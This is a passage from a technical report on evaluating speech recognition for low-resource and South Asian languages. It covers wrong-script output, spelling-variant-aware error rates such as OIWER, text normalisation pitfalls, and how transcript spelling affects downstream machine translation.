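| Malayalam | 63.5% | 98.0% | −23.9 | +6.7 |
| Tamil | 70.1% | 96.4% | −15.8 | +4.9 |
| Pashto | 76.6% | 98.8% | −12.6 | +4.4 |
| Bengali | 89.3% | 97.1% | −5.0 | +0.7 |

Word accuracy also improved, so the gain in translation is not due to script alone. It's hard to say how much each contributed, because WER falls whenever a correct word moves from the wrong script to the right one, and the new prompt also specified the language. A cleaner test would convert the first set of transcripts to the right script by rule and translate those, which would change the script without changing the words.

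Urdu had by far the largest rise in SFR but only the third-largest gain in translation. One possible reason is that NLLB-200 also translates Hindi, which is written in Devanagari and shares most of its everyday vocabulary with Urdu. The model may therefore have been able to translate much of the Urdu written in Devanagari. If so, the harm from a wrong script depends partly on whether the next stage can still process the text.

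Whisper doesn't follow instructions in this way, but a developer can put a sentence in the desired script before its output. Shim and colleagues found that this works less well in smaller models. With Whisper tiny, the added sentence produced only slightly more Cyrillic for Serbian, whereas changing the model's internal activity produced much more. That method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give. Developers can also train the recogniser with a marker that combines language and script, as Meta did for Omnilingual ASR.

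### What SFR misses

SFR can't separate languages that share a script. Pashto, Urdu, Persian and Arabic use the same Unicode block, so a recogniser that transcribed Pashto speech as Urdu text would score 100%. To catch this, a developer can separately count the several Pashto letters that Urdu and Arabic lack. For Rohingya, SFR would work well if the team chose Hanifi, which has its own block, but English output would pass if they chose the Latin system.

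SFR also fails to detect nonsense in the right script. Whisper sometimes transcribed Georgian speech as "Welcome to my channel". SFR catches this error for Georgian but would give the same sentence 100% for Somali, which is written in the Latin alphabet. The average also excludes recordings that produce no text.

Legitimate language mixing lowers the score. In Josh Talks' reference for one Hindi recording, the English word "skin" can be written in either script. The phrase हमारी skin के लिए ("for our skin") has 10 Devanagari characters out of 14, so its SFR is 71%, slightly lower than the 73% for गोली चलाई thi, where the recogniser was at fault. Ordinary digits also count as outside the script.

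A developer has to define the intended script carefully. For Somali, Rahman counts only the unaccented letters A to Z. The same definition would give the correctly spelled Yorùbá word *ọmọ* a score of 1/3.

A recogniser can have a high mean SFR and still have a serious fault. Scribe v2 wrote 6.95% of the Urdu segments in Devanagari, and Josh Talks found that these segments accounted for 52.3% of all the word errors in Urdu, partly because they tended to be long. If all the other segments were entirely in the right script, the mean SFR would still be about 93%. It is therefore worth checking the scores of individual recordings as well as the mean.

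Two other faults are easy to confuse with script substitution because WER penalises all three:

- **Lost diacritics.** The recogniser uses the right script but leaves out marks that the spelling requires, as if it wrote *omo* for *ọmọ*. SFR stays high. Rahman found this to be the main fault of MMS-1B on Indian languages.
- **Repetition loops.** The decoder repeats a word or short phrase over and over. Whisper tiny did this on Somali, with an SFR of 99.2% and a WER of 458%.

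Software that identifies a text's language can sometimes identify the substitute, but it isn't reliable enough to replace SFR. The program that Rahman tried usefully labelled 91% of Gemma 4's faulty Urdu output as Hindi, but it also labelled 83% of the output in correct Georgian script as Estonian.

### Eleven kinds of error in four South Asian languages

Wrong script is only one reason for a high WER. Azeemi, Qazi and colleagues, in *Dissecting ASR Failures in Low-Resource South Asian Languages* (Interspeech 2026), tested two versions of Whisper, two of SeamlessM4T and one of MMS on Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto and Sindhi. The recordings came from FLEURS and Common Voice. Their references use Gurmukhi for Punjabi and forms of the Arabic script for the other three. The paper analyses the errors under 11 headings:

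| Heading | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Wrong script | On Common Voice, Whisper medium's output was faulty for all Sindhi, 95% of Punjabi and 80% of Pashto recordings |
| Type of edit | 77–90% of MMS's errors were substitutions; Whisper medium inserted many more words |
| Repetition | MMS never looped; loops in the other models produced WERs above 200% |
| Numerals | SeamlessM4T spelled out 87–89% of them; Whisper dropped 21–27% |
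| Spelling variants | WER counted valid alternative spellings as errors |
| Confused characters | Pashto had 11,547 mismatches between the Arabic and Persian *yeh*, which look the same |
| Names | Accuracy was usually 5–20 points lower than for other words |
| Words in Latin letters | The models left out 27–62% of them |
| Rare words | Models got 20–62% right, against 49–94% for common words |
| Length | WER averaged about 76% for recordings of one to five words and 46% for those over 20 |
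| Other languages | 12–35% of the characters in Sindhi output came from other languages, mainly Urdu |

The headings overlap, so their effects don't add up to the total word error rate (WER). For example, Whisper got almost no Punjabi or Sindhi names right because it wrote them in the wrong script. The Sindhi figures for Common Voice come from only 40 recordings.

The table includes both real recognition errors and harmless differences. Merging characters that look the same lowered average WER on Common Voice by 3.1 points for Pashto and 0.4 for Urdu. Valid spelling variants within the right script need a different kind of scoring, but a missing name or number is a real error in any script.

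MMS is immune to loops because it assigns a letter or a blank to each short slice of audio, so the length of the recording limits how much text it can produce. Whisper and SeamlessM4T generate text until they produce a stop marker, which may take a long time if the decoder gets stuck.

A WER above 100% doesn't always mean that a model is writing in the wrong language, though Azeemi and colleagues treat it as a reliable sign. The Somali loop had a WER of 458% in the right script. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which tested recognisers on phone conversations in 15 Indian languages, reports an error rate of 296% for GPT-4o mini Transcribe on Gujarati and attributes it to failed language detection and invented text. A WER below 100% doesn't rule out script errors either, because a model may use the wrong script for only some recordings.

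The wrong script also only partly explains the most extreme Pashto result, Whisper medium's WER of 165.3% on Common Voice. Without the faulty outputs, the WER was still about 97%, so the model got almost no words right even when it used the correct script.

### Converting the output to the right script

If a recogniser gets the words right but writes them in the wrong script, a program can transliterate the output, which means replacing the letters of one script with those of another without changing the language. Azeemi and colleagues used rules to convert Whisper medium's Punjabi output from Devanagari to Gurmukhi. Without retraining, WER on Common Voice fell by 25 points, from 104.7% to 79.7%, and CER fell by 62.5 points. The much larger drop in CER suggests that many of the converted words still had only a letter or two wrong.

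The same approach lowered WER for Sindhi by only 7.6 points. More than a third of the Sindhi output was garbage rather than Devanagari, and rules can't recover the words from it.

Josh Talks transliterated the segments that Scribe v2 had written in the wrong script in six languages. It measured the effect with OIWER, an error rate that accepts any listed spelling of a word. In Urdu, the error rate for the whole test set fell by 7.62 points, from 17.9% to about 10.3%. In Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Odia and Telugu, it fell by less than half a point.

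Part of the difference is that Urdu had more wrong-script segments, but transliteration also worked better on each of them. Josh Talks' figures imply that it removed about four-fifths of the word errors in the affected Urdu segments, compared with two-fifths in Punjabi and an eighth in Odia. Hindi and Urdu are so close in speech that a recogniser that mistakes one for the other still gets most of the words right. Odia is a separate language, and when a speaker in one Odia recording said *ei anubhaba* ("this experience"), Scribe v2 wrote the Hindi *yah anubhav*. Converting the letters would produce Hindi in Odia script, which would still score 100% on SFR.

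The segment lengths support the same conclusion. In the five other languages, Scribe v2 mostly chose the wrong script on very short segments, which contain little audio for identifying the language. In Urdu, however, the wrong-script rate rose from 0.86% of segments under three seconds to 18.64% of those over 14 seconds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro put none of the same segments in the wrong script, so bad audio wasn't the cause.

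Before adding a converter to the pipeline, a developer can transliterate a sample of wrong-script transcripts and score them again. If WER barely falls, the recogniser has the words wrong as well as the script. Even a large fall may leave many errors. After its 25-point improvement on Punjabi, Whisper medium still had a WER of about 80%, while the larger SeamlessM4T had a WER of 28.6% on the same recordings without conversion.

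## Scoring transcripts when several spellings are correct

In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) measured how far two acceptable transcripts of the same speech can differ. They ran a version of Canary, an open recogniser from Nvidia, on recordings in 22 Indian languages and asked experienced transcribers to correct its output. The WER between the corrected transcripts and the original human ones averaged 20.4%. It would have been zero if both groups had written the same words in the same way.

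Canary's uncorrected output had an average WER of 20.3% against the same originals, based on the paper's figures for each language. Correcting the output therefore brought it no closer to the originals on average.

Bhogale and colleagues found three causes of the differences between the two sets: valid differences in spelling, occasional mistakes by the human transcribers, and audio so unclear that more than one reading fits. They don't say how much each contributed. The method probably adds to the differences from unclear audio, because a transcriber who starts from a machine's guess at an unclear word may well leave it unchanged. A scorer that accepted every valid spelling would still find the other two kinds of difference.

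### More transcripts, or more spellings

The most direct remedy is multi-reference word error rate (WER), which scores the recogniser's output by its best match among transcripts of the same audio that several people made independently.

In *WERd*, Ali, Nakov and colleagues (2017) had five Egyptian Arabic speakers transcribe two hours of broadcast news, each using the spellings they thought right. Even after the researchers merged a few letters that Arabic writers often interchange, most pairs of transcripts agreed on only 83–87% of the text. A speech recogniser's word error rate (WER) was 42.9–48.9% when scored against any one transcript, but 25.3% when scored against all five together.

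That fall isn't all due to spelling either. Some transcribers wrote "BBC" in Latin letters and others in Arabic ones. Some left out fillers such as *yaʿni* ("I mean"), so the recogniser could include or omit them without penalty.

Multi-reference WER takes a lot of transcription time. Bhogale and colleagues put manual transcription at 2.4 minutes per utterance, so five transcripts take 12 minutes. Five transcribers also can't cover every combination of spellings, so the recogniser may produce a correct version that none of them wrote.

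Ali and colleagues therefore tried scoring against one transcript plus a large list of spelling variants, and called the resulting score WERd. They assumed that two strings are probably the same word if they look alike and occur in the same phrases. They took every run of five to eight words from half a billion Arabic tweets, treating the first two and last two words as the context and the one to four words between them as the target. They paired two targets that shared contexts if their spellings were close enough and one was at least three times as common as the other. This produced 11 million pairs.

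The results depend on how much two spellings can differ and still count as the same word. With the strictest limit, about a tenth of the letters, the scorer used 41 pairs of spellings on the test recordings, and all were correct. With the loosest limit, six-tenths of the letters, it used 865 pairs, and 8% were wrong.

The list's 11 million pairs account for only about 3 points of the 12-point difference between ordinary WER and WERd. Against the first transcript, ordinary WER was 46.2% and WERd was 34.3%, but the same WERd scorer gave 37.4% with no variants. Few low-resource languages have seven billion words of social media text from which to mine such a list.

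Karita and colleagues relied more on dictionaries and context for Japanese. Their scorer turns the reference into a lattice, a network of alternative spellings in which every route from start to finish is an acceptable transcript. One program finds the pronunciation of each word written in Chinese characters and adds its spellings in the two Japanese syllabaries. A translation model converts syllabary spellings into the Chinese characters that suit the sentence. A dictionary adds about 54,000 sets of spellings that are interchangeable in any context.

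The context matters because some respellings change the meaning. *Umai* written in syllables can mean "tasty" or "skilful", and each sense has its own Chinese characters. If the reference is a sentence about ramen with *umai* in syllables, the scorer should accept the characters for "tasty" and reject those for "skilful". Raters judged 95.4% of 913 sampled phrases with respellings to be valid. However, Karita and colleagues had a commercial dictionary and Google's in-house text software, and most languages have nothing comparable.

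### Normalising both texts

Another remedy, which needs no extra transcripts, is text normalisation. A program reduces the output and the reference to a simpler common form before comparing them. It may convert capitals to lower case, remove punctuation, or replace British spellings with American ones, for example. However, a rule that suits one language can badly distort text in another.

The best-known failure comes from the program that OpenAI released with Whisper. For languages other than English, it replaces every character in Unicode's "mark" class with a space. That is mostly harmless in Finnish, because an earlier step merges each accent with its letter. In Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, the marks include most vowel signs. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, show what happens to the Hindi for "this is an example":

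| | |
|---|---|
| Before | यह एक उदाहरण है |
| After | यह एक उद हरण ह |

The word for "example" breaks in two, and है ("is") loses its vowel. हूँ ("am") would shrink to the same single letter, so the scorer would count "am" and "is" as the same word.

The damage makes a recogniser look better. For the small version of Whisper, this normalisation lowered WER by 21.9 points in Hindi, 41.5 in Tamil and 152.2 in Malayalam, compared with 5.1 in English. Some of the fall comes from erasing real differences between words. The rest comes from the denominator, because broken words increase the number of words in the reference. As Manohar and colleagues point out, the developers of MMS and SeamlessM4T used the same routine in their evaluations. A team that compares its WER with a published one should therefore check the normaliser first. (Rahman calculates SFR on raw output for a similar reason, since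 normalisation can inflate it.)

Numbers cause scoring problems even in languages with standard spelling. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) compared two correct transcripts of the same Polish parliamentary speeches, one with numbers written as words and the other with digits. The WER between them was about 2.2%, and it fell to zero when a program converted number words to digits in both.

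The way numbers are written can change which system looks better. On one Polish collection whose reference transcripts spelled out numbers, Whisper had an error rate of 7.9% as released and 7.5% when researchers prompted it to spell them out too. After they converted the numbers in both the references and Whisper's output to digits, the unprompted version did better, with 7.0% against 7.2%.

Converting number words to digits also changes the number of words in the reference, which is the denominator of WER. Kacprzak and Fraś count one word for "1984" in German, four in Polish and six in French. Replacing six words with one shortens the reference, so every other error in the sentence raises the WER more. The conversion can also be inconsistent. Whisper's English rules convert "One hundred, two, one, one" to the single number 10211 but leave "100, 2, 1, 1" as four numbers. Scored against the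 first, the second has one substitution and three insertions, so a perfect transcript gets a WER of 400%.

### Scoring in stages across two scripts

A team can see what each normalisation step does by fixing the reference and changing only the recogniser's output. Garrusi, a Kurdish variety of western Iran, is a useful case. One field collection has transcripts in Latin letters, but MMS-1B, set to Central Kurdish, writes Arabic script. These are its results on 1,722 short recordings from five speakers, with 9,763 words in the reference:

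| Form of the output | WER | CER | Words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script, unchanged | 111.70% | 100.9% | 0 |
| Converted to Latin letters | 102.36% | 57.9% | 949 |
| Spelling folded as well | about 97.5% | 51.1% | 1,415 |

Folding replaces accented letters with plain ones, such as *ā* with *a*, and drops a few marks. Together, the two steps lower the word error rate by about 14 points and the character error rate by half, but most of the word error remains.

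The conversion also makes mistakes, so the remaining error may not all come from the recogniser. Correct Arabic-script transcripts of 148 recordings, put through the same steps with no recogniser involved, have a WER of 47%. The Arabic script leaves out the short vowel *i*, so the converter has to predict where it belongs and often turns *ki* into *k*.

Deleting every *i* from both texts lowers the WER of this correct version to 5.6%, but MMS-1B's WER is still about 94%. Missing vowels therefore explain little of its failure, and most of its errors on Garrusi are probably real.

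Deleting *i* would be a poor general rule, though. In Garrusi it is often the only difference between a noun on its own and one linked to the next word, as in *ban* and *bani*. Deleting it makes about one in six words in the reference ambiguous. The choice also affects comparisons between systems, since MMS-1B's lead over a recogniser trained on Southern Kurdish falls from 10.7 points to 2.1 when the vowel is deleted.

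### How OIWER works

OIWER, the score that Bhogale and colleagues propose, uses a single transcript but lists the accepted forms of each word or phrase. They gave each whole transcript to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, so that it could use the context. It proposed seven kinds of variants, including optional vowel marks, loanword spellings, split or merged compounds, and numbers in digits. Then 61 native-speaking transcribers removed wrong forms and added missing ones.

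This checking took 1.2 minutes per utterance, half as long as writing a new transcript. For the 40,300 utterances in the collection, that is still about 800 hours of work.

An English example shows the scoring:

| | |
|---|---|
| Reference | download the passbook statement today |
| Output | download the pass book settlement today |

Ordinary WER counts *pass* as a substitution for *passbook*, *book* as an insertion, and *settlement* as a substitution for *statement*. That makes three errors in five words, or 60%, although a customer would notice only the error *settlement*.

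OIWER finds the cheapest match by dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from shorter stretches of text. The calculation can go as follows:

1. Divide the reference into slots and list the accepted forms for each. A form may have several words. Here the third slot accepts *passbook* and *pass book*, and the other slots have one form each.
2. Let D(i, j) be the fewest edits that match the first i slots to the first j words of the output. With no slots yet, every output word is an insertion, so D(0, j) = j.
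3. For each i and j, try every accepted form v of slot i and every point k at which the words for that slot could begin. Keep the cheapest combination: D(i, j) = min [D(i − 1, k) + edits(v, output words k + 1 to j)]. The last term is the ordinary word-by-word edit count.
4. Read the total from the last slot and the last output word, then trace back to see which forms produced it.
5. Divide the total by the number of reference words.

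For the passbook sentence, the cheapest route is:

| Slot | Accepted forms | Output | Edits in this slot | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | download | download | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | the | the | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | passbook, pass book | pass book | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | statement | settlement | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | today | today | 0 | 1 |

If the third slot accepted only *passbook*, it would cost two edits and the total would be three, as before.

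The score depends on which version's length the errors are divided by. The original reference has five words, so one error gives 1/5, or 20%. The version that matched, with *pass book*, has six, so one error gives 1/6, or 16.7%. Karita and colleagues divide by the length of the version that matched, although they count characters rather than words. Applied to words, their rule would give 20% to a recogniser that wrote *passbook settlement* and 16.7% to one that made the same mistake but wrote *pass book* as two words.

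Bhogale and colleagues don't specify which count they use. *voi_oiwer*, a scoring program for the later Voice of India benchmark, returns the chosen forms and the total number of reference words, so a team can check the count. It is safer to compare two systems by their edit counts, either directly or divided by the length of the original transcript.

CER again makes a serious error look small. Ignoring spaces, the output differs from the reference by only 3 letters in 33, or 9%, although it names the wrong document. Bhogale and colleagues add the practical objection that correcting one wrong character on an Indian-language keyboard can mean retyping the whole word.

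### What changed when the scoring changed

Scoring Canary with OIWER lowered its average error rate across the 22 languages by 6.3 points, from 20.3% to 14.0%. Nearly all of the reduction was in substitutions, which are the usual sign of respellings. WER-SN, an earlier method that normalises spelling by rules, lowered the average by only 1.5 points because it missed many loanwords and colloquial forms.

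The new score also changed how far apart the systems seemed to be. Canary led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 18.1 points on WER but by 11.5 on OIWER. The effect varied a great deal by language:

| | Canary WER | Canary OIWER | Gemini WER | Gemini OIWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 27.0% | 17.2% | 44.4% | 21.5% |
| Malayalam | 30.1% | 16.0% | 37.0% | 20.8% |
| Hindi | 13.2% | 8.9% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Gujarati | 14.6% | 9.7% | 18.6% | 12.3% |
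| Average of 11 smaller languages | 23.2% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 35.1% |

In Tamil, three-quarters of Gemini's apparent disadvantage against Canary disappeared when the scoring accepted alternative spellings. One likely reason is that Bhogale and colleagues had trained their version of Canary further on Indian speech, so it may have learned spellings closer to those in the reference transcripts. Matching those spellings lowers ordinary word error rate (WER) even if the model recognizes speech no better.

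The last row matters more for low-resource languages because it averages languages such as Bodo, Santali and Kashmiri. Canary still led there by about 18 points after the scorer accepted the spelling variants. Spelling differences had made Gemini look weaker in these languages than it was, but most of the weakness was real.

OIWER closed slightly less than half the gap between ordinary WER and what the paper calls human-perceived error, which is the number of changes transcribers made when they corrected Canary's output. Bhogale and colleagues attribute the remaining 6.9 points to ambiguous audio, especially in Telugu and Konkani. If they are right, listing more spellings wouldn't close the gap.

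The human-perceived error rate may also be too low, because a person correcting a transcript can miss a plausible wrong word, which is then counted as correct. A score closer to the perceived rate is therefore not necessarily closer to the true error rate.

### Three further designs

Later work has changed where the variants come from, what audio the systems face, and what the score reports.

For *Voice of India*, the benchmark of phone conversations, Bhogale and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the human transcript and the outputs of all the recognisers, and had it propose variants and then prune the list. The team flagged any wording missing from the list that at least four of the eight best recognisers agreed on. Human reviewers checked the flagged wordings whose meaning differed most from the reference. If the reviewers found the audio ambiguous, the team accepted both readings.

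The benchmark also doesn't penalise a recogniser for leaving out half-words and hesitations, or for including faint sounds that at least four systems detected but the human transcribers didn't write down. According to Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026), the lenient scoring lowered error rates by roughly 2 to 6 points compared with scoring against a single reference.

Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, aligned the outputs of several strong speech recognisers and treated the differences as candidate variants. They chose this over asking a language model, which might invent forms that nobody writes. A team of 133 annotators across 22 languages then accepted, removed or added forms, and a second annotator verified each list. The final lists average about 1.5 accepted forms per word.

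*Vimarsha* also tests noisier speech. Just over half of its 100 hours come from internet videos, chosen because recognisers' outputs differed or because the videos contained noise, laughter or similar sounds. The best systems had average error rates of about 10–15% on the cleaner recordings and 27–34% on these. Accepting variants lowered Canary's average by 6.3 points, well under half of that difference. A score that accepts variants can therefore greatly overstate how well a system would perform in a live service if it is measured on clean audio.

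*SCRIBE* (Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) matches merged and split words without needing a list of them. Writers of Malayalam and Kannada often join neighbouring words and change the sounds where they meet, a process called sandhi. SCRIBE lets one word match two if the joined form begins like the first and ends like the second, with no more than two characters changed at the join. For example, it would accept *pass book* for *passbook*.

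SCRIBE also reports separate error rates for words, numbers, punctuation and specialist terms. On Malayalam legal text, the team's own recogniser had a WER of 44.5%. Its SCRIBE rates were 16.0% for words, 12.1% for punctuation, 1.3% for legal terms and 0.9% for numbers. The paper compares the 44.5% with the 16.0%, but only the first figure includes punctuation. The SCRIBE total of 30.3% is a better comparison and still shows a large reduction.

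Language experts graded 80 transcripts in each of three languages to check the separate rates. For numbers in Malayalam, the correlation between SCRIBE's error rate and the experts' grades was −0.92, where −1 would be perfect agreement. For WER it was −0.03, or practically none. SCRIBE's advantage was much smaller for ordinary words, and in Kannada there was none (−0.48 for SCRIBE, −0.49 for WER). SCRIBE is thus mainly useful for showing what kind of error a system makes. WER counts a wrong section number in a legal document the same as a missing comma, although the wrong number matters much more.

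*SCRIBE* criticises OIWER as costly and unable to resolve merged words. OIWER is costly, but the second criticism holds only for merges missing from its list of variants, since the variants its transcribers checked include split and merged words.

### Whether lenient scoring hides real errors

Accepting more spellings risks accepting a wrong word. The reported error rates, 8% for the Arabic list at its loosest setting and just under 5% for the Japanese list, are low enough that most of the accepted differences were harmless, but they don't show how serious the bad entries were. One entry that treated the Arabic words for "asked" and "leaked" as variants would do more harm than many entries that confused two fillers.

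Some lists deliberately accept more than spelling variants. Josh Talks treats the formal Hindi *ve* ("they") and the colloquial *vo* as interchangeable, although they sound different. The instructions for *voi_oiwer* include an example, not taken from the benchmark, that accepts either *duniyā* or *vishva*, two different words for "world". But a recogniser that wrote *vishva* when the speaker said *duniyā* would have made a recognition error, even if the translation were the same. That error is tolerable in a voice assistant but not in a court record.

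Spelling variants generated by a language model may be unreliable if no one checks them. Bhogale and colleagues scored the same utterances twice, once with Gemini's unedited lists of variants and once with the lists that people had checked. The coefficient of determination, which measures how closely the two sets of scores move together, was 0.89 out of 1. They conclude that the unedited lists can replace the checked ones.

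That result supports using unedited lists to find which recordings a system handles badly, but it is weaker evidence that the error rate is right. If Gemini's lists were too generous by a similar amount everywhere, all the scores would be too low and the two sets would still correlate. The checkers also started from Gemini's suggestions, so they may have accepted some bad ones. And a single figure for 22 languages could hide poor lists in the smallest, which have the least training text for a language model.

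Taking variants from the outputs of the systems being tested is riskier. Suppose a caller says *statement* on a bad line and four recognisers transcribe it as *settlement*. Reviewers listen, decide that the audio could be either, and add *settlement* to the list of accepted variants. This is fair to the recognisers, since a person might have made the same mistake, but it misleads a team that wants to know how often callers get the right document. Agreement between recognisers is also weak evidence when they were trained on similar data, because they may share mistakes.

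A system whose output helped build the list of accepted spellings also has an advantage, because its odd spellings could be included while those of a system tested later could not. *Vimarsha* doesn't name the recognisers that produced its candidate spellings, so readers can't rule out an overlap with the ten it tests. Some of its authors work for Sarvam, which makes two of those ten. However, its annotators reviewed every list, which is a safeguard against this bias.

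In *Voice of India*, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the lists and was also one of the models tested. There is no sign that this put it ahead, since Sarvam Audio beat it in all 15 languages. Gemini 3 Pro, a related model, came first in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, where a favourable list could plausibly help. It may also be better at those two varieties, and the published scores can't separate the two explanations.

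Newer systems can still do well. In August, Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026) listed a newer system, Indic Transcribe Core, at 9.0% on Tamil, compared with 14.2% for the best system in April. If the lists hadn't changed in between, any advantage for the earlier systems was evidently too small to keep Indic Transcribe Core out of first place.

It is unclear how much human checking the *Voice of India* variant lists received. *Building Voice of India* credits native-speaking linguists with making them, and Mitesh Khapra, one of the researchers, calls the variants "manually curated" in a report from Josh Talks. But the paper also describes a language model that proposed and pruned the variants, with people reviewing certain flagged passages. If linguists approved every list, the model's suggestions would mostly not be a concern.

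A team can test its own lists by taking correct transcripts, replacing some words with similar-sounding wrong ones, and counting how many of the wrong words the lenient scorer accepts. The replacements should include names, numbers, negations and pairs like "asked" and "leaked". The team can also rebuild the lists without one system's outputs and see whether that system's score gets worse.

Reporting strict WER next to the lenient score shows how many differences the list removed from the error count. Native speakers can then check a sample of these differences. They should compare each word with the audio, because a spelling that reads well may still be the wrong word. Even a correct word may be spelled in a way that the translator handles badly, and comparing the output with a transcript will not reveal this.

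## What translation systems do with imperfect transcripts

A lenient scorer has a list of accepted spellings, but the translator has no such list and translates whatever text it receives.

### One transcript out of many

A recogniser usually ranks several candidate transcripts, and most pipelines pass on only the first. Min, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When End-to-End is Overkill*, measured how many correct words this loses, using English speech with Chinese translations. The top candidate contained 92.0% of the words in the correct transcript and the top 20 together contained 95.5%, so some correct words appeared only in candidates that the translator never received.

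The top-ranked of the first five candidate transcripts gave the best BLEU score only 45% of the time when each was translated separately. This figure exaggerates the loss from using only the top-ranked transcript, because picking the best of the five requires a reference translation, and a small change of wording can greatly change the BLEU score of a single sentence. Giving the translation system all five candidates at once raised BLEU only from 36.8 to 36.9. Aligning their matching words first helped more, but the scores stayed well below the 40.2 for translation from text.

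Candidate transcripts of English speech differ mostly in their words. In a language without standard spelling, different spellings of one sentence can leave less room for candidates with different words, but they also make the translator more likely to receive a spelling that appeared in its training text.

### One sentence in two spellings

Nigerian Pidgin is an English-based language with about 100 million speakers. Linguists have proposed spelling standards for it, but ordinary writers haven't adopted them. Lin, Scholman and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Orthographic Variation Improves NLP Performance for Nigerian Pidgin*, respelled Pidgin sentences using patterns from real texts. Here is one of them:

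| | |
|---|---|
| Original | Wetin we fit do so that our character go dey better? |
| Respelled | Wetin we fit do so dat our karakter go dey betta? |
| Meaning | What can we do to improve our character? |

Before translating, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into pieces from the translator's fixed vocabulary. Suppose the translator began as an English model, as Lin and colleagues' did. Its vocabulary has the common English words as whole pieces, along with fragments such as *wet*, *in*, *de*, *y*, *d*, *at*, *kar*, *ak*, *ter*, *bet* and *ta*. (This vocabulary is invented, and a real one would split some of the words differently.)

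A simple tokeniser takes the longest piece that matches the start of a word, then does the same with what remains. For *karakter*, that gives *kar*, then *ak*, then *ter*. The whole sentence comes out like this:

| Original | Pieces | Respelled | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| wetin | wet + in | wetin | wet + in |
| that | that | dat | d + at |
| character | character | karakter | kar + ak + ter |
| dey | de + y | dey | de + y |
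| better | better | betta | bet + ta |
| six other words | 6 pieces | six other words | 6 pieces |
| **Total** | **13** | **Total** | **17** |

The translation system then replaces each piece with a list of numbers learned from the sentences containing that piece. The numbers for *better* come from many sentences about things improving. But *betta* starts with the piece *bet*, which also appears in sentences about betting. If *betta* was common in the training text, the system will have learned what its two pieces mean together. Otherwise, it has to infer the meaning from the surrounding words.

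Random typing errors cause translation systems to split words into more pieces. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) replaced letters in English text with their neighbours on the keyboard. The average number of pieces per word rose from 1.40 to 2.20 in NLLB and from 1.25 to 2.71 in a small English–French translation model.

The number of pieces per word may differ much less between established spellings. Aromanian, a Romance language of the Balkans, has two competing orthographies, and *Dialectal and Low-Resource Machine Translation for Aromanian* (2024) reports 2.36 pieces per word in one and 2.52 in the other.

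Models often perform worse on text that is split into more pieces. *ALEE* (2026), a test of models that represent the meaning of sentences as numbers, found an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.986) between the number of pieces and performance across six written varieties of Romansh. However, the varieties split into the most pieces may also have the least training text, so the splitting may not be the cause.

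### Wrong words, lost boundaries and fluent output

A sound-alike error can produce a familiar word that the translation system processes normally. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, the speaker talks about recording a transaction in a distributed "ledger", and the recogniser outputs "lecture". The system translates "lecture" as it would any other word, so the error passes into the translation. WER counts this as one substitution, the same as for a spelling variant such as *adviser* in place of *advisor*.

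Many recognisers leave out punctuation. "Don't stop taking the tablets" and "Don't. Stop taking the tablets" have the same words but opposite meanings, and a scorer that ignores punctuation gives either one a word error rate of zero against the other. The speaker's pause may have made the meaning clear, but the translation system receives only the text.

Neither kind of damage is necessarily visible in the translation. Peters and Martins swapped neighbouring letters in a growing share of the words in French text and translated it into English. NLLB and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, kept producing fluent English even as the quality of the translation fell.

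### Spellings that people accept and translators don't know

Stages that learned from different texts may expect different spellings, as in the Lebanese example of "I tell you". Lin and colleagues counted the spellings of "because" in three collections of Pidgin text:

| | because | bikos | cause | cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 265 | 1,108 | 0 | 0 |
| JW300 (religious magazines) | 1,504 | 1,613 | 23 | 0 |
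| Naija Treebank (conversations) | 243 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

A recogniser trained on transcripts spelled like the Bible text would write *bikos* about four times in five. Any sensible list of variants would include *bikos*, so OIWER would not count it as an error. But *bikos* does not appear in the Treebank, so a translator trained only on the Treebank would have had no examples of it.

The same can happen with a single letter. *Improving Neural Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages with Multilingual Transfer Learning* (2022) looked at Aymara, an Andean language whose writers don't consistently distinguish *c* from *k*. The form *ukhamarak*, with or without further endings, occurs 489 times in the training text, and *ukhamarac* never does. The paper's system translated into Aymara, and the spelling difference prevented a BLEU match. A system translating out of Aymara would receive *ukhamarac*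 as input, with no examples of that spelling in its training text.

A lower OIWER therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better translation. If a new recogniser gets more words right but writes them in spellings that are not in the translation system's training text, OIWER falls but the translation may stay as bad as before. Bhogale and colleagues validated OIWER against the corrections that human transcribers made, which is a good test of whether people accept the text, but not of whether a translation system can use it. Strict WER could even be a better guide to translation quality, provided the reference transcripts follow the spelling of the system's training text.

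It is safer to choose a recogniser by the quality of the translations it leads to. In *JU-CSE-NLP's Cascaded Speech to Text Translation Systems for IWSLT 2025*, Dhar, Lahiri and colleagues (2025) translated English speech into Bengali, Hindi and Tamil. They picked the small version of Whisper because it gave the best BLEU with their translator, although Whisper large-v3 had a slightly lower WER (20.6% against 21.1%). The error rates are so close that this is only a minor reversal in ranking.

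### Experiments that change only the spelling

How often the mismatch does harm depends on how well translators cope with unfamiliar spellings, and few experiments isolate this.

Meoli and Wdowiak (2026), in *Climbing the Ladder*, come closest. They translated Sicilian into English with NLLB, using the same English references for three versions of the Sicilian text:

| Sicilian text | BLEU | chrF |
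|---|---|---|
| As printed | 30.67 | 56.31 |
| Spelling rules applied | 30.79 | 56.49 |
| Contractions expanded and accents removed as well | 30.61 | 56.36 |

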